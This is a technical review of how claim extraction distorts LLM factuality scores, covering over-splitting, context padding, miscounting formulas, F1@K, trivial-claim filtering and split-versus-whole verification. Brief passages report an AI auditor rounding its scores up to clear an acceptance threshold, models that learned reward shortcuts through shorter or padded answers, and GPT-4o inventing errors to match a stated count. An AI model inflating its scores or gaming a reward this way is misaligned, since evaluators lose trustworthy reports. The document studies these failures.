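Over-splitting mainly changes the number of claims, and therefore the score. It rarely makes a single claim harder to verify, but it can leave fragments that no evidence could refute. For example, one text asserted that other countries had proved the US drug regulator wrong to withdraw its approval of hydroxychloroquine for COVID. The extractor's list included "Other countries have proved something" but no claim that the regulator was wrong. Splitting too little also makes verification more lenient. *Distill and Align* describes a recurring pattern in which the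 verifying model accepts a claim with several parts when the evidence supports only some of them.

A completely false text can get a perfect score if the extractor alters its meaning. Marcos and Rizal founded neither institution, so all four negated claims are true and the verifier should pass them. It is harder to notice when the extractor silently corrects an error. In Huang's example, the extractor turns a false statement about Lanny Flaherty into a claim with a true birth date, and the system that wrote the false statement gets the credit.

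*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) has the extractor copy claims word for word to guard against such corrections. But the copied claims keep their pronouns, so they may not be self-contained.

### How much context a claim should carry

Adding context to a claim creates its own problems. *DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) gives the example of a biography that calls Quentin Tarantino one of the most influential directors in 1930s cinema. The result for this sentence depends on whether and when the pipeline adds context.

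| Procedure | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split only | He was a director; he was highly influential in directing | He worked in 1930s cinema | 2/3 |
| Split, then add context | None | Tarantino was an influential 1930s director; he worked in 1930s cinema as an influential director; he was highly influential in directing in the 1930s | 0/3 |
| Add context, then split | Tarantino is an American filmmaker; he was an influential director; he was highly influential in directing | He worked in 1930s cinema | 3/4 |

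If the sentence is only split, a verifier may take "he" to be someone else. Adding context after splitting identifies Tarantino but also spreads the false decade to all three claims. Adding context before splitting produces an extra claim, that Tarantino is an American filmmaker. This claim counts twice because it was already extracted from the previous sentence.

DnDScore gives the verifier the bare claim together with a version with added context, and asks for a verdict on the bare claim only. The evaluation used biographies by 12 language models, which Min and colleagues had released with FActScore. The verifier was a small model from 2023 based on Llama 7B, so the absolute scores are out of date.

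| What the verifier judged | Average score |
|---|---|
| Bare claims | 33.0% |
| Claims padded after splitting | 46.0% |
| Claims from text padded before splitting | 44.6% |
| Bare claims with context alongside (DnDScore, four variants) | 41.5% to 61.5% |

To see where verdicts changed on the same biographies, Wanner and colleagues used DnD, an extractor that writes each claim both with and without added context. Adding context changed about 16% of the verdicts from unsupported to supported and about 3% from supported to unsupported. In almost half of the changes to supported, the version with context replaced a pronoun with a name. For example, the verifier rejected "She has appeared in several television series" but accepted the same claim with "Susan Sarandon" in place of "She".

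Padding a claim with context can also introduce an error. The bare claim that the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera began his wrestling career passed, but the padded version failed because it gave him another wrestler's real name. With DnDScore, the claim correctly passed.

Padded claims also repeat each other more than bare ones do. A filter that removes duplicates kept about 22 of DnD's 36 bare claims per biography but only about 20 of the padded ones.

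Wanner and colleagues did not compare these verdicts with human ones, so the experiment shows how sensitive a score is to context but not which procedure is most accurate. Compared with judging bare claims alone, DnDScore moved 16.5% of verdicts to supported and only 0.5% to unsupported. The higher scores are doubtful because a weak verifier could have treated the padded claim as evidence. The prompt introduces the padded claim with the words "Given the following context", and the padded claim usually restates the bare one.

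### Claimify, an extractor that can decline

All of these procedures assume that a sentence has one correct reading. Metropolitansky and Larson at Microsoft Research built Claimify, an extractor that extracts no claims from a sentence when it can't determine the correct reading. It takes a question and an answer, splits the answer into sentences and puts each sentence through three language-model stages.

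1. *Selection.* The model decides whether the sentence contains anything verifiable and removes the rest. From a sentence about an explosion that can spin a neutron star to "mind blowing speeds", up to 600 rotations per second, it keeps the number and drops the adjective.
2. *Disambiguation.* The model looks for words with an unclear referent and for grammar that allows two readings. For instance, a sentence may state that AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B. Each company may have done both or only one. If the question and the preceding sentences would lead most readers to the same interpretation, the model rewrites the sentence accordingly. If not, Claimify discards it.
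3. *Decomposition.* The model splits what remains into self-contained claims and puts inferred words in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

Claimify runs its selection and disambiguation stages three times, and a sentence needs two successes to continue. It discarded between 2.4% and 5.4% of sentences as ambiguous, depending on the model. It discards the whole sentence even if part of it is clear. In one case, the meaning of "10 years from now" was unclear, as was which statements came from CNN, so Claimify discarded a sentence that also contained a checkable statement that solar power emits no greenhouse gas.

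#### How Metropolitansky and Larson measured quality

They ran Claimify and three other extractors on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot, with GPT-4o as the model for both extraction and grading.

For *entailment*, GPT-4o judged whether each claim follows from its source sentence, the context and the question. In a manual check, the most common failures were claims that added outside knowledge or made invalid inferences. For example, one claim attributed the Curiosity rover to NASA, which is true but wasn't in the answer.

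For *coverage*, GPT-4o broke each sentence into elements, labelled each element as verifiable or not, and checked which ones appeared in the extracted claims. For example, "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes" has three elements, and a good extractor keeps the stars and the stripes but leaves out "iconic" because it isn't verifiable.

The test for self-containedness was whether missing context changes the outcome of the fact-check. GPT-4o rewrote each claim with as much context as possible, a search collected evidence for both versions, and GPT-4o judged both. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations", from a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles, reads well on its own, but a search might find Smith opposing regulation of AI. A claim also fails if the evidence found for it supports it but not the longer version. "Miller has been described as an architect"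 could be supported by evidence about a building architect, when the original sentence was about the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies.

| Extractor | Claims that the source entails | Verifiable elements covered | Unverifiable elements excluded | Claims that pass the self-containedness test (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 80.6% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% | 78.3% |
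| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% | 78.2% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% | 78.4% |

Claimify strikes the best balance between capturing verifiable content and leaving out unverifiable content. VeriScore's claims are just as faithful, but it misses 44% of the verifiable elements, which fits Hu and colleagues' finding of a tendency to omit context. DnD and SAFE extract most of the unverifiable material along with the verifiable material.

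Claimify's coverage figures are probably slightly too high. Metropolitansky and Larson excluded the sentences that Claimify had discarded as ambiguous, so discarding them did not lower its score. They also excluded the 19% of sentences where GPT-4o's labels for the elements conflicted with the annotators' label for the sentence, and these were probably among the harder ones. When they checked 806 coverage labels by hand, they disagreed with only 25, but in 24 of those GPT-4o had counted a missing element as covered.

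The differences in self-containedness are small, and the test is noisy. Adding context reversed the verdict on 11.5% of Claimify's claims and on 12% to 13% of the other extractors' claims. But for another 5.8% of Claimify's claims, the search for the longer version failed to find support even though the evidence for the shorter version supported both. Some of the reversals may therefore come from the search rather than from missing context. Removing the disambiguation stage lowered Claimify's balanced coverage score from 83.7 to 75.9 but made no significant difference to self-containedness.

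### Why reported error rates differ

A more recent audit found far fewer problems. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash extracted 410 claims from 15 answers, and two of the researchers read them all. One claim misstated the answer, 13 others were accurate but needed outside context, and three claims were missing from the lists. The error rates are therefore about 0.2% for faithfulness, 3.2% for self-containedness and 0.7% for omissions. For Claimify, the corresponding figures are 1.0%, 19.4% and 12.4%.

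The sample is small enough that one error in 410 claims would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.4%, even if the claims were independent. But chance can't explain most of the gap, and the two studies differ in several other ways.

The kind of text may affect how often the source supports the extracted claims. Bouchard and colleagues used biographies and answers to requests for facts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. These texts consist largely of plain statements about one subject. Copilot's answers also contain advice, speculation and introductions to lists, and annotators found a factual claim in only 63% of the sentences. Wanner and colleagues found that the source sentence supported about 96% of DnD's claims on biographies, while Metropolitansky and Larson measured 89.1% on Copilot's answers. Part of this difference may arise because DnD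 has no instructions for sentences without factual claims, but the models and the method of checking also differed.

Metropolitansky and Larson repeated their tests with other models. With Mistral Large instead of GPT-4o, the share of VeriScore's claims that the source entails fell from 99.2% to 80.2%, while Claimify's fell only from 99.0% to 95.4%. A published error rate for an extraction method therefore does not reliably predict the error rate of the same prompt on another model.

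Audits differ in what they count as missing context. Bouchard and colleagues counted a claim as lacking context if a reader couldn't interpret it alone, while Metropolitansky and Larson counted it only if the missing context affected the fact-check. Metropolitansky and Larson would accept the claim that "the court" halted the Florida recount and so helped secure Bush's presidency, because only one court fits. A strict reader would object that the claim doesn't name the court. But a reader would probably see nothing wrong with the claim about John Smith's views on regulation, even though its missing context affects the fact-check.

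Bouchard and colleagues did not count over-splitting, but some audits do. *MedRAGChecker* (2026) reports it in 12 of 50 lists of medical claims, and invented claims in about 6%. Its extractor was a small model trained to imitate a larger one. For one answer, the larger model extracted the claim that metformin works by reducing glucose production in the liver, and the small model stated nearly the same thing twice.

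The reported error rate also depends on the unit counted, and audits that count faulty lists or passages will tend to report higher rates than audits that count faulty claims. The audit of 410 claims found 17 problems in 15 answers, more than one per answer, even though over 96% of the claims were fine. *VetScore* (2026), for instance, reports issues in 9% of the passages checked, most of them minor.

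An auditor who reads only the extracted claims can't see what is missing. In the comparison with Claimify, VeriScore would have come first if only faithfulness had been measured, even though it missed almost half of the verifiable content. In the metformin example, the answer also called metformin the first-line treatment for type 2 diabetes. Neither model's claims, as printed, include this, but the example appears only as a case of over-splitting.

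Bouchard and colleagues looked for omissions by counting missing claims, whereas Metropolitansky and Larson counted missing elements of sentences. Counting missing claims can easily overlook a lost "because", since the claims it connected are still on the list of extracted claims.

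## When claims are miscounted

An extractor can state every claim correctly and still return the wrong number of claims. In the Marrow example, the correct list has ten claims and the encyclopedia article supports eight of them, so the score is 0.80. The table shows how the score changes with different lists from the same biography, assuming the verifier makes no mistakes.

| What the extractor does | Supported claims | Claims on the list | Score |
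|---|---|---|---|
| Lists each claim once | 8 | 10 | 0.80 |
| Misses one unsupported claim | 8 | 9 | 0.89 |
| Misses one supported claim | 7 | 9 | 0.78 |
| Splits one unsupported claim into three | 8 | 12 | 0.67 |
| Splits one supported claim into three | 10 | 12 | 0.83 |
| Invents one unsupported claim | 8 | 11 | 0.73 |
| Lists every claim twice | 16 | 20 | 0.80 |

Duplicating every claim in the list doesn't change the score, because the score is a ratio. The other mistakes do change it, and a mistake with an unsupported claim changes it four times as much as the same mistake with a supported one, because the biography has four times as many supported claims. The imbalance grows as systems become more accurate. If one of a text's 50 claims is unsupported and the extractor misses it, the text gets a perfect score, while missing one of the other 49 barely changes the result.

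To get a general rule, suppose a text has $N$ claims and a true precision of $p$. Let $r_1$ be the average number of claims that the extractor lists for each supported claim in the text, and $r_0$ the average number for each unsupported claim. The list then has $pNr_1$ supported and $(1-p)Nr_0$ unsupported claims, and the score is

$$p' = \frac{p\,r_1}{p\,r_1 + (1-p)\,r_0}.$$

If $r_1 = r_0$, the two cancel and the score is correct. Miscounting therefore biases precision only when it depends on whether the evidence supports the claims. An extractor that misses 30% of supported claims and 30% of unsupported ones leaves the score unchanged on average, although the score rests on fewer claims. An extractor that misses only 5% of the claims raises the score from 0.80 to 0.84 if all the missed claims are unsupported. An overall omission rate, such as the one from Metropolitansky and Larson's coverage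 figures, doesn't distinguish between these cases.

We should expect $r_1$ and $r_0$ to differ. Claims that an extractor invents often have no support anywhere, which raises $r_0$. Trivial claims, such as "Ilse Marrow was a person", are nearly always true, which raises $r_1$.

Splitting a false claim can lower or raise the score. Suppose the extractor divides the false claim about two expeditions to Nepal into "Marrow led two expeditions", "Marrow went to Nepal twice" and "Two of Marrow's expeditions went to Nepal". All three are false, and the score is 8/12, or 0.67. If the extractor instead writes "Marrow led an expedition", "Marrow's expedition went to Nepal" and "There were two expeditions", only the last is false, and the score is 10/12, or 0.83. The formula covers only the first case, because it assumes that every fragment has the same verdict as the original claim. It also can't describe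 a false claim that the extractor adds to a flawless text, because such a text has no unsupported claim to count it against.

When an evaluator compares systems, what matters is whether the ratio $r_1/r_0$ is the same for each of them. The formula is equivalent to

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{r_1}{r_0}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p},$$

so a shared ratio multiplies every system's odds by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. A ratio that varies with writing style can reverse the order. Suppose two systems have true precisions of 0.80 and 0.84. If the extractor counts the first system's claims correctly but lists a third too many unsupported claims for the second, the second system scores just under 0.80 and drops to last place.

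### Scores that reward quantity

Precision alone gives full marks to a system that writes one safe sentence. In 2024, Wei and colleagues proposed a measure called F1@K in the paper that introduced SAFE, and Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, adopted it. If a list has $C$ claims and the evidence supports $S$ of them, the measure combines

$$P = \frac{S}{C}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K}.$$

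$K$ is the number of supported claims an answer needs for full recall. An answer with no supported claims scores zero.

When $S$ is at most $K$, the formula for F1@K simplifies to $2S/(C+K)$. With $K = 20$, Marrow's biography scores 16/30, or 0.53. If the extractor lists every claim twice, the same biography scores 32/40, or 0.80. Each extra supported claim adds 2 to the numerator and only 1 to the denominator, so an extractor that splits true statements finely can raise the score a lot. An invented unsupported claim lowers F1@K only from 0.53 to 0.52, while it lowers precision from 0.80 to 0.73. Once an answer has $K$ supported claims, its recall stays at 1, and doubling its claims again doesn't change the score.

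Song and colleagues set $K$ to the median number of claims extracted from all the models' answers in a domain. This corrects for an extractor that doubles the claims in every answer, because $K$ rises to 40 and the score for Marrow's biography returns to 0.53. But it doesn't help if the extractor splits one system's prose more finely than another's. It also makes each score depend on the other systems in the comparison, because adding several systems that write long answers raises $K$ and lowers the scores of short answers.

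The definition of the median also varies. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which runs VeriScore with GPT-5, uses the median number of *supported* claims. If a typical answer has 20 claims, 15 of them supported, Marrow's biography scores 0.53 when the median counts all claims and 0.64 when it counts only supported ones.

Other evaluators fix $K$ in advance. *HalluLens* (2025) gives results for 2024 models on LongFact, a set of prompts that call for long factual answers. GPT-4 Turbo's F1@$K$ was 95.0 with $K = 64$ but 66.4 with $K = 178$. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8%, but its F1@64 was 73.5.

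If all of Haiku's answers were alike, those two figures would imply about 39 supported claims per answer. An extractor that split the same text into about 65% more claims, at the same precision, would find 64 supported claims and raise Haiku's score to about 96. GPT-4 Turbo would gain little or nothing because, judging by its two scores, it already had full recall at $K = 64$. Haiku would move ahead even though neither system's answers had changed. This calculation is rough because real answers vary in length, but it shows how much scores at a fixed $K$ depend on the extractor.

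### The same texts with different extractors

The most direct test is to score a fixed set of texts with several extractors. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) did this with the biographies that Min and colleagues released, 500 from each of 12 models. It also introduced DecompScore, which measures the extractor instead of the biography. A verifier checks each extracted claim against the sentence it came from, and DecompScore is the average number of claims per biography that pass.

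Most of the extractors were prompts for the same OpenAI model. One of them, R-ND, followed Bertrand Russell's idea of atomic facts, so each claim states one property of one thing or one relation between two things. PredPatt instead used a program to split each sentence along its grammatical structure and a language model to turn the pieces into sentences.

| Extractor | Claims per biography | DecompScore | Average factual precision |
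|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE's prompt | 20.2 | 20.0 | 33.0% |
| Prompt with a grammatical parse | 28.1 | 27.1 | 33.8% |
| FActScore's prompt | 32.6 | 31.7 | 35.3% |
| FActScore's prompt with one example | 33.9 | 33.4 | 35.3% |
| Chen and colleagues' prompt (2023) | 32.9 | 32.1 | 34.9% |
| R-ND | 43.5 | 42.3 | 33.0% |
| PredPatt | 33.2 | 29.2 | 24.1% |

R-ND lists more than twice as many claims as WiCE's prompt, yet both give an average precision of 33.0%. PredPatt lists about as many claims as FActScore's prompt, but its average precision is 11 points lower. The number of claims therefore explains little of the variation in average precision, as the formula predicts when $r_1$ and $r_0$ rise together.

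The source sentence supports only 86% of the claims PredPatt adds, compared with 96% or more for most other methods. PredPatt produced "Rights are civil" from a mention of civil rights and "The bachelor possessed a master's degree" from a sentence about John Nash's education. Neither is likely to appear in Wikipedia, so both probably count against a biography that never made them.

Scores for some individual systems shifted more than the averages. GPT-4's precision was 51.1% with R-ND and 56.1% with Chen and colleagues' prompt. When WiCE's prompt replaced FActScore's, the three Alpaca models, which wrote the shortest biographies, lost 3 to 6 points, more than any other system. A length penalty probably explains part of this. *MedScore* notes that the original FActScore code lowers the score of texts with fewer than ten claims. WiCE's prompt yielded only about 11 claims per Alpaca biography,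 compared with about 17 for FActScore's.

The order of the 12 systems changed much less than their scores. It was identical with four of the seven extractors. WiCE's prompt swapped two pairs of neighbours, and the one-example version of FActScore's prompt swapped one pair. Only PredPatt changed the top of the ranking, moving GPT-4 from first to third, behind ChatGPT and Alpaca 65B. The source sentences supported 94% of the claims PredPatt extracted from Alpaca 65B's output but only 83% of those from GPT-4's, so extraction errors affected GPT-4 more.

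This stability is only partly reassuring. With FActScore's prompt, the 12 systems' scores ranged from 13.5% to 55.9%, and even large measurement errors may not change the order of systems that far apart. Changing the extractor could easily reverse the ranking of two current systems whose scores differ by only a point or two.

Wanner, Ebner and colleagues prefer the extractor with the highest DecompScore, as long as reading its claims confirms that they are small and cover the text. This check is essential because DecompScore rewards quantity, so an extractor that listed every claim twice would double its score.

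The counts differ far more for medical answers. *MedScore* applied three extraction methods to the same 300 answers, which a language model had rewritten from doctors' replies on Reddit. Annotators then checked the claims from three of the answers and counted a claim as valid if it was complete, verifiable, self-contained and not a repeat.

| Extraction method | Claims per answer | Answers with no claims | Valid claims in three answers |
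|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 28.6 | 0% | 14 of 75 |
| MedScore | 13.6 | 0% | 28 of 39 |
| VeriScore | 3.9 | 14.7% | 9 of 10 |

FActScore's method extracted the claim "I spoke to your doctor" from a sentence about a patient's concerns over tetanus, and no medical reference can confirm that claim. Suppose the three answers contained no errors, and the verifier passed every valid claim and rejected the rest. The answers would score 19% with FActScore's claims, 72% with MedScore's and 90% with VeriScore's. Real verifiers will pass some invalid claims, and three answers are a very small sample, but the example shows how unverifiable claims lower the score of a correct text.

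A high share of the claims VeriScore extracted were valid, but it extracted only a third as many valid claims as MedScore did. In a second set of answers, which ordinary users had written on Yahoo, VeriScore extracted no claims from 54% of the answers. For an answer with no extracted claims, precision is undefined and F1@K is zero regardless of the answer's quality.

*MedScore* reports that the factuality score varied significantly with the extraction method, the reference material and the verifier. It can't show whether these choices would change how competing systems rank, because each method scored only one set of answers.

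### Padding a text with safe claims

A writer can also inflate the score by adding trivial claims. If Marrow's biographer adds ten statements as trivial as "Ilse Marrow was a person", the score rises from 8/10 to 18/20, or 0.90, even though the two unsupported claims remain. In the formula, this padding raises $r_1$ and does not change $r_0$.

In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained two models to write biographies of this kind. One version of each model wrote trivial statements, and the other repeated easy facts in different words. The researchers then scored the biographies with and without CORE, their filter for extracted claims.

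| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral 7B, trivial | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral 7B, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trivial | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4% | 5.4% |

GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, outscored ordinary Mistral biographies by 28 points once it had learned to write trivial claims. Repetition didn't work as well for GPT-2, probably because a model has to produce at least one correct fact about a person before it can repeat it.

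CORE runs between extraction and verification and chooses which claims to check. It first weights each claim by how informative it is. The user supplies statements that hold for anyone in the domain, such as "X is a person" or "X is famous", and a model estimates how probable the claim is given each statement. The weight is the negative logarithm of the highest probability, so a claim that follows from "X is a person" gets a weight near zero.

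The filter then selects the set of claims with the greatest total weight, under two constraints. The source sentence must entail at least a chosen share of the claims in the set, and no claim in the set may entail another. For instance, "Michael Collins was a pilot" follows from "Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission", so the filter can keep only one, and the weights favour the longer one.

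The weights also stop a writer from gaining credit by listing alternatives. A text saying that a coin landed both heads and tails would score 50% if the extractor split it into two claims. CORE keeps the combined claim when it is less probable than the product of its parts' probabilities, so this text scores zero.

In another test, Jiang and colleagues replaced about half of the supported claims in ordinary biographies with false ones, then added trivial or repetitive sentences. With enough padding, the altered biographies scored higher than the originals on FActScore, but never on FActScore with CORE.

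The filter also lowers the scores of ordinary text, by between 0.4 points for biographies scored with SAFE and 12 points for medical answers. Some of this reduction is legitimate. In Marrow's biography, the claim that her *Alpine Mosses* came out in 1951 arguably implies that she wrote the book. CORE would then drop the claim about authorship, and the score would fall from 0.80 to 7/9, or 0.78. But the filter doesn't distinguish bad lists of claims from good ones. When *MedScore* applied CORE to its own claims from the three annotated answers, valid claims fell from 28 to 19 and invalid ones from 11 to 7, so the share of valid claims hardly changed.

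Honest writing can also produce repeated claims. Song and colleagues give an example in which SAFE extracted four claims about Longwood House: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. If the last two are false, one exaggeration counts as two false claims, while the obvious fact that the house is a place counts as a true one.

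Training can produce the same kind of exploitation without anyone intending it. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, found that models trained on factual precision alone learned to write shorter and less detailed answers. A reward for detail can lead to a different shortcut. When they asked one model who Leon Wildes was, it identified him as an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. They settled on the reward

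$$\frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu J,$$

where $F$ is the number of supported claims, $T$ is the number of all claims, and $J$ is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from a reference model and 0 if not. The constants $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the weights.

The resulting model had a hallucination rate 23.1 points lower across six benchmarks and made 23% more supported claims, with no loss of overall helpfulness. But the reward still depends on how many claims the extractor counts. If it lists Marrow's ten claims twice, the first term rises from 0.73 to 0.76 and the logarithm from 2.20 to 2.83. A model therefore has an incentive to write sentences that split into many claims, although the logarithm limits the gain and the judge may penalise obvious padding.

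### When one claim matters more than the others

When every claim counts equally, the weight of a fact depends on how many claims the extractor splits it into. An evaluator who thinks Marrow's expeditions matter three times as much as any other fact would count the false claim about them three times, for a score of 8/12, or 0.67. An extractor that splits that claim into three false ones produces the same score, though nobody decided that the expeditions were more important.

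*All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) tests how much a key error lowers the usual scores. For its VITALERRORS dataset, GPT-4o answered 6,733 questions in a paragraph each. It then produced two altered versions of each answer, one without the most important piece of information and one with that information wrong. For a question about Geronimo's tribe, the wrong version replaces "Apache" with "Sioux" in the first sentence.

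GPT-4o also labeled each extracted claim as vital, okay or less important for answering the question, regardless of whether it was true. The results below are for questions with a single answer.

| Measure | Original | Key fact missing | Key fact wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Precision on vital claims only | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Answers with any vital claim unsupported | 45.0% | 42.2% | 89.5% |

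Altering a response so that it answered the question wrongly lowered its FActScore by about 6 points, close to what simple counting predicts. Responses had about 22 claims each, so one more unsupported claim would lower the score by 4.5 points, and the alteration evidently affected slightly more than one claim. Only about four or five of the claims were vital, so the same error lowered precision on vital claims by 24 points. For open-ended requests such as biographies, where GPT-4o labelled about 11 claims as vital, precision on vital claims fell by only 7 points.

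The strictest measure, in the last row, flags nine in ten of the wrong answers, but it also flags 45% of the originals. Some of the originals probably contain errors in vital claims, since GPT-4o wrote them without checking. Even so, an evaluator couldn't use this measure alone to pick out the altered answers.

No version of precision detects a missing fact, because an omitted claim isn't among the claims extracted from the answer. To find omissions, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues used a separate list of facts that a good answer should contain, which GPT-4o drew from reference documents. The share of vital facts found in the answers fell from 52.4% to 27.5% when the key fact was missing. The method works best when a question has one clear answer. For a biography, there is no agreed order of importance, and the list depends heavily on which documents the model is given.

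Importance labels don't solve the miscounting problem either. If a vital claim is split into three, all three fragments may be labeled vital, and the error then counts three times. To prevent this, an evaluator would have to assign the weight to the original statement and divide it among the fragments. The study does not specify where numerical weights should come from.

### Totals that the judge states itself

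A standard pipeline counts the verdicts in code, so the division is always right. An evaluator who asks one model to list the claims, judge them and report the score in a single answer also depends on that model's arithmetic. The model might mark eight of Marrow's ten claims as supported and then report a score of 0.70.

Such errors also occur in neighbouring tasks. In *Automatic Legal Writing Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o graded two legal essays item by item and got both totals wrong. It reported 4.60 where its item scores added up to 4.80, and 3.50 where they added up to 3.70.

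*The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) describes an AI auditor of research packages that, in 17 of 23 cases, rounded its overall average up just enough to clear the threshold for acceptance. Errors in one direction are more worrying than random slips, which tend to even out over many texts. The auditor also identified planted flaws as critical but did not lower the relevant score as far as the rubric required. The paper recommends that models produce findings and that code compute the verdict from them.

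Some models miscount lists even when counting is their only task. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, asked seven open-weight models how many words were in lists of 3 to 15 common English words. Accuracy ranged from 30% to 86%. Qwen 2.5 32B could count every list of ten words correctly but only 5% of lists of eleven, because it often replaced an odd number with a nearby even one. When a model gave a wrong count, a simple statistical probe could usually recover the right one from its internal activations, so the error seems to arise late, as the model produces the number. These error rates don't carry over to current judges, which are stronger than the models tested and have an easier task if they number their claims.

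None of these studies measures how often a judge's stated total differs from the count of its own claim verdicts, and there appears to be no published rate. This matters little in practice, because counting the verdicts in code eliminates the error and takes almost no effort.

However, code can't repair the list itself. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, Yang (2026) asked six models to list the language errors in 123 short passages and then state the total. Some prompts stated how many errors the passage contained, and that number was sometimes wrong. When the stated number rose by four, the totals from the four GPT and Claude models rose by 3.3 to 3.7, while those from the two Gemini models barely changed.

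Giving GPT-5.4 the correct number of errors raised its score for agreement with the true count from 0.58 to 0.99, but its score for finding the right errors stayed at about 0.20. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found one when the prompt gave no number. When the prompt gave the number as six, it listed the same error and five that did not exist, so code that counted the list would also have returned six.

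## Splitting compared with judging the whole text

The most direct way to test whether splitting helps is to give a verifier the same items twice, once whole and once as lists of claims, and compare both sets of verdicts with human labels. The split version needs an aggregation rule because the human label applies to the whole item. In several of these experiments, the "whole text" is a single sentence, which leaves less to gain from splitting than a long answer would.

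### Conflicting results in 2023 and 2024

Kamoi and colleagues reported in 2023 that splitting made existing entailment models more accurate on several datasets. An entailment model estimates whether one text follows from another. Many of the training sets available then used very short source texts. GPT-3.5 did the splitting, and annotators who checked its work on 700 Wikipedia sentences found a missing or misstated claim in only 8.6% of them.

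On the WiCE dataset, the best entailment model without extra training labelled 75.1% of whole sentences and 79.6% of single claims correctly. But higher accuracy on single claims doesn't guarantee higher accuracy on sentences. If a sentence has three claims and the verifier's mistakes are independent, a verifier that is right about 79.6% of claims gets all three right only about half the time. Some of those mistakes don't affect the sentence's label, because wrongly rejecting one claim can't change the label of a sentence that already contains an unsupported one.

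A year later, *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) found almost no benefit from splitting. The study combined ten datasets in which people had checked statements against documents, split the statements with Kamoi and colleagues' prompt, and applied the "all must pass" rule. GPT-4's balanced accuracy went from 75.3% to 75.6%, while the cost of running it on the test set rose from $107 to $212. The balanced accuracy of seven smaller, specialised verifiers changed by between −3.3 and +1.2 points.

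Changes on individual datasets were larger than these averages and went in both directions. GPT-4 gained 5.6 points on answers from AI search engines but lost 2.8 on WiCE. AlignScore, a small model trained to judge whether a text agrees with its source, gained 13.2 points on one set of news summaries and lost 2.1 on WiCE.

In an example from Tang and colleagues, a summary states that some airlines consider weather and labour problems to be beyond their control, "but experts disagree". In the source, the expert disagrees only about labour. If the sentence is not split, the verifier has to detect that it makes two claims about what experts think and that one of them is unsupported. Tang and colleagues trained their own verifiers, also called MiniCheck, on artificial examples that require this kind of checking. The best of them lost 1.4 points when it received split claims, although two others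 gained slightly.

They also tried a cheaper method on summaries of interviews and council meetings, in which GPT-4 read the source and the whole summary, then labelled every sentence in a single call. Its balanced accuracy was 72.3% on the interviews and 79.7% on the meetings, compared with 71.4% and 79.9% when it judged each sentence separately. The cost fell from $16.70 to $6.72. Identifying which sentences are wrong may therefore not require a separate call for each one.

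In all these tests, the verifier received the same documents whether or not the statement was split. The results therefore do not show whether splitting helps a pipeline search for evidence, though Tang and colleagues think it may.

### Three extractors and three verifiers on the same items

Hu and colleagues set out to explain the conflict by varying the extractor, the verifier and the length of the input. They used four datasets:

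- WiCE, with 382 Wikipedia sentences
- ClaimDecomp, with 400 political claims
- FELM, with 184 ChatGPT answers to questions of general knowledge
- BingChat, with 396 answers from Microsoft's chatbot, about ten times as long as the sentences in WiCE

GPT-4o-mini split the items using the prompts from VeriScore, WiCE and FActScore. The verifiers were AlignScore, GPT-4o-mini and a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck. An item passed if the harmonic mean of its claim scores exceeded 0.5. In the undivided condition, the pipeline used the whole item as both the search query and the statement to verify. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent, where guessing scores 50.

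| Dataset | Verifier | Undivided | VeriScore's prompt | WiCE's prompt | FActScore's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE | AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 56.9 |
| WiCE | MiniCheck | 80.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 71.1 |
| ClaimDecomp | AlignScore | 51.4 | 53.9 | 55.2 | 56.5 |
| ClaimDecomp | MiniCheck | 59.5 | 59.3 | 59.2 | 56.7 |
| ClaimDecomp | GPT-4o-mini | 58.4 | 59.4 | 58.2 | 58.1 |
| FELM | AlignScore | 50.9 | 56.1 | 51.0 | 54.5 |
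| FELM | MiniCheck | 56.8 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| FELM | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3 | 67.3 | 64.4 | 57.9 |
| BingChat | AlignScore | 50.2 | 51.8 | 54.6 | 53.0 |
| BingChat | MiniCheck | 52.2 | 56.9 | 50.5 | 50.7 |
| BingChat | GPT-4o-mini | 54.6 | 54.2 | 55.9 | 49.6 |

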